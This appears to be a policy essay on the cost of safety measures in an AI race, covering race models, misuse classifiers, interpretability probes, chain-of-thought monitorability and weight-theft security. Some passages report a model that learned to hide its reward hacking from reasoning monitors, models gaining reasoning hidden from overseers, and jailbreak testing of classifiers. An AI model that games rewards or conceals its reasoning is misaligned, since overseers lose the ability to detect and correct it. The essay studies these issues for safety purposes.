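A developer can bear more if its rivals respond to its caution by becoming more cautious. Gan tests this by making one of the three companies slow down drastically, to the pace that would be best for all three together. The other two reduce the share of compute they spend on research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If all three slowed to that pace, it would fall to 6 per cent. One company's restraint achieves 27 per cent of what a common rule would, and milder restraint achieves 28 to 30 per cent, slightly less than one company's share of the field. But the company that slows down gives up nearly all its chance of the prize. An agreement that leaves each company free to choose its speed, as the White House Accord of September 2026 does, doesn't make it easier for one to slow down alone.

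In UChicago Harris's more hopeful account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan's algebra helps to explain the difference. With N companies, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a company is worth without it. For two companies that is always true. For three the prize must be worth more than three times as much, and for four more than eight times. Below the threshold rivals speed up, and exactly at it, where Gan's main case lies, they do nothing. A developer with one serious rival can therefore expect more from setting an example than a developer with several.

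Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when a company would slow down alone and when it would do so only together with its rival. They consider two companies that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the better of their two models is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's.

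A company that races instead of keeping capability level with safety gains extra capability at the rate 1 − g. If both companies race, their profits grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β), because each company's progress cancels part of the other's gain. If the hazard of racing is lower than this, both race and no promise to slow down can last. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α, so it slows down only if the hazard is higher than that. With g at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, the threshold is 0.5 when both race and 1 for a company slowing down alone.

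Between the thresholds, both companies may race or both may hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. A conditional commitment can work there, but a company that holds back unconditionally loses more than it gains. Above the upper threshold, a leader gains from holding back for a while even if its rival never does. If the hazard doesn't depend on how far capability is ahead of safety, faster safety research lowers both thresholds, and raising g from one half to three quarters halves them.

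Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model. If rivals see a company's progress only after a lag, the company can race unnoticed and gain a lead of 1 − g times the lag. If g is one half, a six-month lag allows a three-month lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company would shorten the lag. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that more information can increase the danger. With two teams and an enmity of 1, they put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent if neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and at 67 per cent if both know everything. Their teams choose only once, so a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions, and nobody can respond later. AI companies watch one another for years and can adjust, so the case for openness is stronger, except perhaps near the end of the race.

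*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people, recruited online and matched in 172 pairs. Each person played a company in the race and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

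From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. The researchers had predicted that a maximum of 90 per cent would make people safer than one of 60 per cent, but it did not. A player's general taste for risk did not predict their choices either. The higher rate in the 10 per cent group is itself doubtful evidence of an effect, because the researchers recruited that group later and its mix of nationalities was different. South Africans made up 69 per cent of it, against 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group.

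The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing the unsafe one by about a third. This result came from an exploratory analysis and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). It lost significance when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, the effect disappeared or reversed.

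The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. In the analysis without interactions between the factors, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were more than twice as high after an unsafe move by the opponent. Players may have copied caution as well as recklessness, which would fit the hopeful view that restraint can spread. But the study shows only an association, and members of the public playing for £2 are a poor stand-in for company boards.

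### What the models leave out

Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions. Gan chose the value of a head start, rather than observing it, so that three racing companies would each put half their compute into research. If a head start matters half as much, they put in only 8 per cent and the probability of catastrophe is 49 per cent. If it matters twice as much, they put in all they can and the probability is 81 per cent. No value leads them to put in half if the race would last less than about 13 months at full speed. The models are therefore more reliable on what makes a measure easier to adopt, such as a longer lead or fewer rivals, than on how many days of delay a company can bear.

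Whether the race has a single prize is also open to dispute. AI companies earn money throughout the race, and a company that is second this year can be first the next, so a model with one decisive prize exaggerates how much a short delay hurts a developer. But if AI systems soon take over AI research, a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up, and the single-prize model would be fair. A developer that expects this should treat each day of its lead as more valuable than Gan's figures imply.

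Armstrong and colleagues treat safety as one quantity that always slows a team down. But security can lengthen a team's lead, and a filter may reduce sales without taking any research time. It makes sense to apply the limit to the whole set of measures and then choose the ones that remove the most danger per day of delay.

Reputation is also largely missing, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge of their own experiment. Gan's model leaves customers' payments out of what companies try to maximise, so a company can't win business by being trusted. A developer that can estimate the customers or recruits it gains can correct for this by using net cost instead of gross cost. Han and colleagues do include a penalty for carelessness, since unsafe players risk being caught and losing that round's earnings. But in a short race for a large prize, the penalty is too small to change what players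 do.

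## Interpretability tools, misuse classifiers and readable reasoning

A developer with a short lead is most likely to have time for safety measures that it can add to a model while other work continues. These include interpretability tools, misuse classifiers, and training that keeps the model's written reasoning informative for the people who check it. Each can currently delay a leading company by a few days. Sceptics may suspect that the delays are short because the measures are weak, so knowing the delay is of little use without some idea of how much assurance each measure provides.

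### Probes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that a conversation is about making a weapon. Developers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.

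A probe uses activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion weights. A probe covering every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier built on a model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. By the same method, Gemma needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds less than 0.001 per cent.

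*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking every conversation with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of serving customers. The best probes performed about as well as a classifier made by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe passed only uncertain cases to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google used these findings to build the probes it now uses to safeguard Gemini.

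Building a good probe takes more effort than running one. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts cost over ten times as much. A cheaper fix was to change how the probe combines its scores. Averaging over a long document dilutes the scores of a few harmful lines, so the new design keeps the highest scores instead. But none of the techniques tested did much to stop attackers who adapt their requests to the defence.

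A probe changes the model's answers only when it triggers a refusal. Mistaken refusals are a particular risk in cybersecurity, because an attacker's request can look much like a defender's and somewhat like an ordinary programming request.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Researchers who want to find out what else a model represents often use a sparse autoencoder, because individual activations are hard to interpret when each tends to be involved in many unrelated concepts. The autoencoder has an encoder, which converts the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and a decoder, which rebuilds the original activations from the few nonzero features. Researchers then look at which texts activate a feature and give it a name, such as "legal language" or "apology".

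Training these tools takes far more computing power than training a probe. To train Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15 per cent as much compute as it had used to train Gemma 2 9B, and stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations. Following features across several layers is harder still, according to the technical paper for its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), because the decoder connects every pair of layers. A simple method therefore needs a hundred times as much computation for ten layers as for one. The team used software that skips calculations with zeros, so that computation grew roughly in line with the number of layers.

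Suppose a company's final training runs take a tenth of its total compute, and it uses 15 per cent of that tenth on such tools, or 1.5 per cent of the total. If all of that comes out of the compute set aside for research, and research gets 50 per cent of the total, the simple rule for converting compute into time gives a delay of about eight days. A company with a specific question could train far fewer autoencoders than Google did for public use, and so use correspondingly less compute. Researchers can study a model without changing it, so the quality of its answers doesn't suffer.

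Interpretability so far provides evidence for release decisions but does not settle them. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include assessments of its models' behaviour that "meaningfully" incorporate interpretability, and tests in which people try to defeat the company's auditing methods. These plans apply to models that can replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic will publish the notable findings in reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

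Sparse autoencoders offer limited assurance. If a feature associated with deception becomes active during a test, researchers have a reason to investigate, but the model may be deceptive even if no such feature does, because the autoencoder rebuilds the activations imperfectly and may have missed the relevant one. According to Google DeepMind's account of Gemma Scope, earlier designs made it hard both to detect which features were present and to estimate their strength. DeepMind's newer design reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

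### How misuse classifiers became cheap

Anthropic's misuse classifiers show how research can reduce an alignment tax. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to forbid, to generate many artificial examples. They trained two classifiers on these examples, one to screen users' requests and one to screen the model's answers as it produced them. The classifiers were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get past a model's safeguards, and especially universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field. The system added 23 per cent to the compute needed to run the model and refused 0.38 per cent of customers' queries.

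Cunningham and colleagues then rebuilt the system in three steps. The first was an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request that led to it. This is harder to fool, because some harmful answers look harmless out of context, but it used 50 per cent more compute than the older pair of classifiers.

Next they put a cheaper classifier in front of the exchange classifier. The cheaper one screens every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to the larger one. It can tolerate many false alarms because a flagged exchange gets a second look rather than a refusal. This arrangement, called a cascade, cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier alone. A newer underlying model and more efficient software accounted for a threefold saving, and the cascade for the rest.

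The final system replaces the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which sends about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight, which works well because the probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes. It uses about one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needed.

The table lists the systems in order. A serious failure is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The last column assumes that serving customers takes 45 per cent of the company's compute and research takes 50 per cent. It also assumes that the older design increases the compute needed to serve customers by 23 per cent, and that all of the increase comes out of the research share.

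| System | Compute compared with older design | Customer queries refused | Serious failures per million attempts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 | 61 days |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 | 98 days |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 | 16 days |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 | 2 days |

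On these assumptions, the finished system adds about 0.8 per cent to the cost of serving customers, and the delay falls from two months to two days.

The refusal rate fell from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but most of the improvement came from something other than the new architecture, since Anthropic's newer version of the older design already refused only 0.073 per cent of queries. The finished system refuses slightly more than the two-stage cascade did, but still only one query in 2,000, and some of those queries deserved refusal. If revenue fell in the same proportion, the loss would delay a company that spends its revenue on chips by about three hours. Biologists and chemists get more than their share of these refusals, but Anthropic can exempt trusted users from the classifiers.

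The evidence that the system resists jailbreaks is good but limited. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the finished system and found one serious failure. At the older design's failure rate, they would have found about four. Even at that rate, they would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance, so the test does not firmly establish that the new system is stronger than the older one, but it does give good reason to think it is not much weaker. No tester found a universal jailbreak that made the system answer all eight questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. Experts outside the test programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although they needed a great deal of effort and automated tools.

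Developing the system also took staff time. The paper has 29 authors, many of whom worked on the software that runs the classifiers. But this was largely a one-off expense, and Anthropic made the same saving available to other companies by publishing its methods. Publishing them does little to help rivals build more capable models. OpenAI already had its own two-stage filter, whose first stage detects whether a conversation concerns biology, so Anthropic is not the only company paying for filtering.

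These figures are for filters covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few customers ask about. A filter for cyberattacks has to separate harmful requests from the programming work that many customers pay for, so it will probably cost more in lost sales. An inadequate filter can also delay a product, as when Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Even so, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, whatever other companies do.

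### Why leaving reasoning unpenalised costs little

Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass through its layers, so for a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result, feeds that back in as input and continues from there. The resulting text, called the chain of thought, often reveals what the model is trying to do. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from what the observer can see.

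A developer can keep a model's written reasoning informative mainly by not penalising it, which means scoring only the final answer during training. This takes no extra chips and little staff time, and the model can still learn to give better answers. The developer may be tempted to penalise the reasoning when a model writes that it intends to cheat, because it is easy to train the model not to write such things.

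*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally covered the model's reasoning too. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned, and that someone relying on its reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

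In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This run was small and was not part of any production model, and other penalties might have different effects. But the result suggests that a developer loses nothing of value by not penalizing the reasoning, since the penalty made hacking harder to see without making it rarer.

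The reasoning is useful enough to protect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In almost all of them, a monitor that read the chain of thought detected much more than one that saw only actions and answers. The method did poorly on one test of flattery, where the models' reasoning seldom showed their motives. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that changes in how developers build models could make this kind of monitoring impossible.

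### The monitorability tax

A developer can also make reasoning easier to monitor by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. In the same work, OpenAI trained a series of models of different sizes, the largest with over a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. A smaller model that reasoned at length could reach similar scores in mathematics, science and programming to a large model that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor because it did more of its work in text. But it used more compute per answer, and it was slightly less capable than the large model would have been with the same extra compute. OpenAI calls this loss the monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and did not count the longer wait for an answer.

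A company would lose much less time by using the smaller model only for its riskiest work. Suppose the smaller model needs 20 per cent more compute per answer, serving customers takes 45 per cent of the company's compute, and the extra compute comes out of research. The company would fall about 52 days behind if it used the smaller model for everything, but only about two and a half days behind if it used it for the riskiest 5 per cent of the work. OpenAI found another selective method: asking the model follow-up questions about a suspicious answer and reading the reasoning behind its replies. This uses extra compute only when somebody wants a closer look.

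A developer needs few resources to track monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides a prompt that any capable language model can use to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of OpenAI's test data along with code, so other developers needn't build their own. The prompt measures how readable the reasoning is under ordinary conditions, so it cannot replace tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

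### What could make readable reasoning expensive

Readable reasoning takes little effort to maintain, partly because models have needed to write things down and have been poor at disguising what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described this weakness as reassuring. Both conditions are now changing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes help models reason without text. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and training on text from other models can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

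Pretraining's effect on readable reasoning is the hardest to avoid. Pretraining aims to reduce a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that models with lower perplexity are better at solving problems without writing out the steps. If the relationship holds, a developer could fully protect readable reasoning only by giving up one of its main sources of progress, which no company in a close race would do alone.

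A more specific choice is the model's architecture. A looped transformer, also described as having recurrent depth, passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing the next token, so it can do more work between written words. In September 2026, news reports suggested that OpenAI's Astra used this design. According to Hashim, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that if the reports were true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) is more cautious and questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning.

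A company that rejects such a design gives up the progress it would have brought. On Epoch AI's capability index, where one point equals about 26 days, rejecting a design worth three points would put the company about 78 days behind a rival that adopted it. Few companies have that much lead to spare. A promise to avoid the design would therefore make more sense as a conditional commitment, though competitors would need a way to check one another's architectures.

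OpenAI's position shows how strong the pressure may be. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, helped write the 2025 warning by Korbak and colleagues. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has also warned against a race into unmonitorability. He told Kahn (*Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, 2026) that OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. Yet the company's newest model at the time seemed to do less of its reasoning in text. Constantin adds that developers report on monitorability to the EU's AI Office under the EU's code of practice. If competitors see these reports, they could more easily tell whether others are holding back.

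Research may also make it easier again to keep reasoning readable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's own answer. The method needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to deceive one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. The result is encouraging, but restoring readability to deliberately altered test models is easier than preserving it in a frontier model that has little need to write its reasoning down.

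### Whether the tools are cheap because they are weak

Engineers cut the cost of running misuse classifiers about fortyfold by reusing computations the model had already performed and reserving expensive checks for suspicious cases. There is no sign that the classifiers became weaker, so the sceptic's explanation is mostly wrong for them. A company can also spend part of the saving on more protection. Tripling the compute for the finished system would still add only about 2.4 per cent to the cost of serving customers.

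The explanation fits probes better when they are used alone. A probe is inexpensive to run because its calculation is very simple, which also helps explain why it can fail on unfamiliar inputs. The explanation fits sparse autoencoders least well, since they cost much more than probes and give less definite answers. Readable reasoning can reveal a great deal at almost no cost, but this depends on how current models work, and a developer cannot count on that lasting.

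Even a weak measure can be worth adopting if it slows the developer only slightly. By Gan's racing hurdle, a measure that causes a two-day delay is worth adopting if it would remove about 0.4 per cent of the total danger when all three leading companies adopted it. A filter that makes it much harder for amateurs to get help with biological weapons plausibly removes that much. But a measure can meet this hurdle without showing that a model is safe. A classifier for weapons questions doesn't detect whether a model would sabotage its developer's research, and a harmless-looking chain of thought doesn't rule out a motive the model never wrote down. Misuse classifiers also protect only the copies of a model that the developer controls, so anyone who steals the weights can run the model without them.

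## Protecting model weights from theft

A developer that prevents the theft of its weights keeps a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it, and also protects its own lead. Security work slows the developer down, but preventing theft can offset some of that lost lead time. The more likely a theft is, the larger the offset.

### The break-even chance of theft

Suppose a company is six months, or about 182 days, ahead of a rival that might steal its weights. A security measure would delay the company by 14 days and prevent all theft for a year. A theft would wipe out the whole lead. If the yearly chance of theft is p, a company without the measure loses 182p days on average. The measure pays for itself if this is more than 14 days, so the break-even chance is

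p = 14/182 = 7.7 per cent a year.

A shorter lead or a leakier measure raises the figure.

| Lead that a theft would wipe out | Break-even if the measure stops every theft | Break-even if it stops half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| 6 months | 7.7% | 15% |
| 3 months | 15% | 31% |
| 1 month | 46% | 92% |

Some of the assumptions make security look less worthwhile than it is. If the same 14 days provided two years of protection, a 3.9 per cent yearly chance of theft would be enough to justify the security measures.

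Other simplifications in the formula overstate the benefit of security. The formula treats the loss as permanent, but a thief gets only today's model. If the thief's own research stayed six months behind, the company would regain its full lead after six months. The loss might last, however, if the stolen model could do AI research and so speed up the thief's work. The formula also ignores the possibility of stealing from another company. If a less secure American company is two months behind the leader, a foreign rival can steal that company's model instead and end up two months behind. The leader's own security then protects only two months of lead, and the break-even chance rises to 23 per cent. Security is therefore worth more to a company when its close competitors are secure too.

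Nobody knows the chance of theft. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, reports a poll of security professionals who largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. If the chance over that period is 90 per cent, it is nearly 40 per cent a year, or about 15 per cent a year for each of three equally likely victims. If it is 50 per cent, each victim's chance is about 5 per cent a year. The break-even figure of 7.7 per cent is between these two estimates, so a company that cared only about its lead could reasonably adopt or reject a two-week measure.

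### RAND's five security levels

The cost of security depends on which thieves a company wants to stop. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND set out five security levels after interviewing experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop and includes every measure from the levels below. Dean's forecast summarises the resources RAND expects each kind of attacker to have.

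| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000, several days | Multifactor login, access controls, standard commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000, several weeks | Weights only on servers, hardware keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months | Tightly restricted access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
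| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies in ordinary operations | Up to $10 million, a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that keep weights encrypted during use, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion, several years | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, protection equivalent to that for top secret material, eight layers |

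In a race between countries, the main threat is theft by a state, so only the top two security levels are meant for the case in the calculation. The most capable states can run more than a hundred ordinary operations a year, but they reserve their top-priority effort for a handful of targets. A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious candidate, so SL4 might fail to protect the models a company most needs to keep secure.

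RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They disagreed most about the measures that would most harm productivity and collaboration. The levels are therefore a better guide to what security requires than to how much theft it prevents.

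### The cheap steps

Costs rise steeply from one security level to the next, but some of the most useful steps are inexpensive. One is to require a hardware key, a small device that an employee has to connect or touch to log in. Using the key takes a few seconds, and a thief who has only the password cannot log in.

Reducing the number of people with access does little to slow research if most researchers don't need to handle the weights directly. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company could interact with the weights in their daily work. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. A controlled interface resolves much of this disagreement because researchers can run and study the model through it but cannot copy the weights.

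Limits on outgoing data work because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. A frontier model's weights take up about two terabytes, according to Dean's forecast. If a data centre could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 200 days to steal them. Ten gigabytes also holds about 2.5 billion tokens of text, more than any research team could read, but a service with a billion daily users could send each of them fewer than two words a day. The limit would therefore interfere little with a research system but severely restrict a popular product, which may be why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about it.

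If all these steps together took 1 per cent of researchers' time, the company would lose about a day of progress a year, based on the earlier estimates of how much progress depends on staff. Even if the steps stopped only one theft in ten, a yearly theft chance of between 4 and 9 per cent would be enough to justify them.

### The expensive steps

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, has the most detailed account of what the top level would involve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a first draft in March 2026, puts all development, training and internal use of a protected model on a network with no outside connection. The weights are kept in enclaves on that network. Each enclave is inside a single building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing data should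 prevent theft even if every other defence fails.

Staff would have to carry any data above the limit between buildings on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could prevent a company from training one model across several sites. A company that trains this way would then have to fit each run into one site or do without some of its chips.

The buildings would follow the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets, with shielding against the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. Staff with the highest clearance would work in pairs around the most sensitive equipment, and they and their references would be interviewed first. The chips need security features that current products lack and that manufacturers take years to add. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, estimates that full-scale SL5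 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the US government own them.

Day-to-day work would suffer as well. Thiergart (2025), who was then co-leading the task force, said in the talk *Security* that the compartments used in secret government programmes "would incur prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Compartments can also keep safety methods from colleagues who need them. Government clearances take too long, many of the best engineers are not American citizens, and few of them want to move to a remote data centre. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* that a company investigating a suspected intrusion may have to leave expensive chips idle.

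No one has yet published a figure for how much SL5 would reduce research productivity. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that it had built prototypes of isolated environments and was running work in them to measure the loss, but gave no result. Until a figure is available, a developer can use a simple rule based on its lead. A measure that slows progress by 10 per cent for a year delays a developer by about 36 days, which is a fifth of a six-month lead, so it is worth adopting only if the yearly chance of theft is at least 20 per cent. With that lead, the break-even chance is always twice the slowdown. A 25 per cent slowdown would need a 50 per cent chance of theft every year, and few companies believe they face that.

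Lost sales may matter less than they seem to, because the isolated network is for a company close to automating its own research, when a model is worth more used internally than sold. Such a company could isolate its newest model and sell access to older ones in ordinary data centres, though the older ones would be easier to steal.

### How long SL5 would take

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The task force aims to ensure that by 2028 or 2029, a company that chooses SL5 can put it in place within six months. Dean's scenario allows about 12 months to move from SL3 to SL5, but only with top-priority help from the government. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

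On the default path, companies will probably automate research before they reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

A company can shorten the gap without slowing its research. The task force's first draft covers only items with long lead times, such as buildings and chips, because nobody can add them quickly. The think tank IAPS argues in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that security features are simpler and cheaper when builders include them from the start. If a company designs its next data centre so that the site can be isolated later, the upfront cost is mostly money, and the company can put off the loss of productivity until the threat justifies it.

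### Where the companies stand

Anthropic has the clearest published position. Its July 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that automate AI research. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 alone, arguing that if one developer stopped to add protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. For models that automate AI research, it does promise to complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.

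Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes those projects and illustrates the choice between less and more demanding security measures. In February the company listed seven candidates, including a programme for vetting staff in high-risk roles and a system in which even its own researchers would never directly access the raw weights. It chose two others, the mock isolated environment and a way to check that an answer came from a particular set of weights, which would reveal whether an attacker had swapped or altered the model. In May it postponed the first deadline for the isolated environment from May to September so that it could move people to a broad programme of ordinary improvements.

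That was probably the right order. RAND advises companies to finish one security level before spending heavily on the next, since a thief needs only one way in, such as a careless contractor. Anthropic now aims to complete a strong majority of the ordinary improvements by July 2027, and it delayed its next training run partly to improve the security of its weights. The October prototype left out most of the physical security, but the company plans to run some models in isolated environments for actual use soon.

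OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised less when Nevo reviewed their policies in 2025. DeepMind planned SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, but SL2 would not protect those models from organised criminals or insiders. OpenAI named no concrete security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. DeepMind has since replaced the version Nevo read, according to the list in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so the criticism of DeepMind may be out of date. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head both contributed to the task force's draft, though contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it.

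Companies' promises are also an imperfect guide to their security in practice. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Standards for the higher levels are now being developed, and the programme of a July workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards agency, listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and the task force's standard for SL5. Harjas (2026) reports in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a security start-up called Hacktron broke into OpenAI that same month by taking over two employees' accounts. This is a bad sign for a company that a state may try to steal from, although it doesn't prove that anyone could have taken the weights.

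### Why companies still spend too little

Researchers notice security measures whenever they have to wait for permission or find that a tool is missing, but they rarely see a theft. RAND found that most intrusions by the most capable attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and national security experts told RAND that victims of state attacks almost never reveal them. A manager who sees no theft therefore cannot tell whether the defences worked, nobody attacked, or a thief got away unnoticed. This makes security rules easy to relax when a project is late.

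Much of the harm from theft also falls on people outside the company. The break-even calculation counts only the company's lead and omits anyone a criminal or hostile state might hurt with the stolen model. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, which does not affect the company's profits in peacetime. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), each further layer of protection is much more expensive than the last, while the benefits spread across society. A separate RAND study of the nuclear, chemical and health care industries found that the bodies that set security rules there did so because they believed market forces were not enough.

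### Rivals do not slow down

Protecting its weights does not help a company stay ahead of a rival that would never steal them. If an honest American rival is three months behind, spending two weeks on security cuts the lead to two and a half months. Security makes up for that lost time only against rivals that would otherwise steal the weights, so a company that worries mainly about American rivals will expect to lose more time on balance than one that worries mainly about China.

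Competitors can also catch up without stealing weights. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. The NSA, CISA and FBI reported in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and that such campaigns significantly shorten development. Research ideas leak even more easily. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. If these leaks would have cut a six-month lead to four months anyway, preventing a theft preserves only four months of lead, and the break-even chance for a two-week measure rises from 7.7 to 11.5 per cent.

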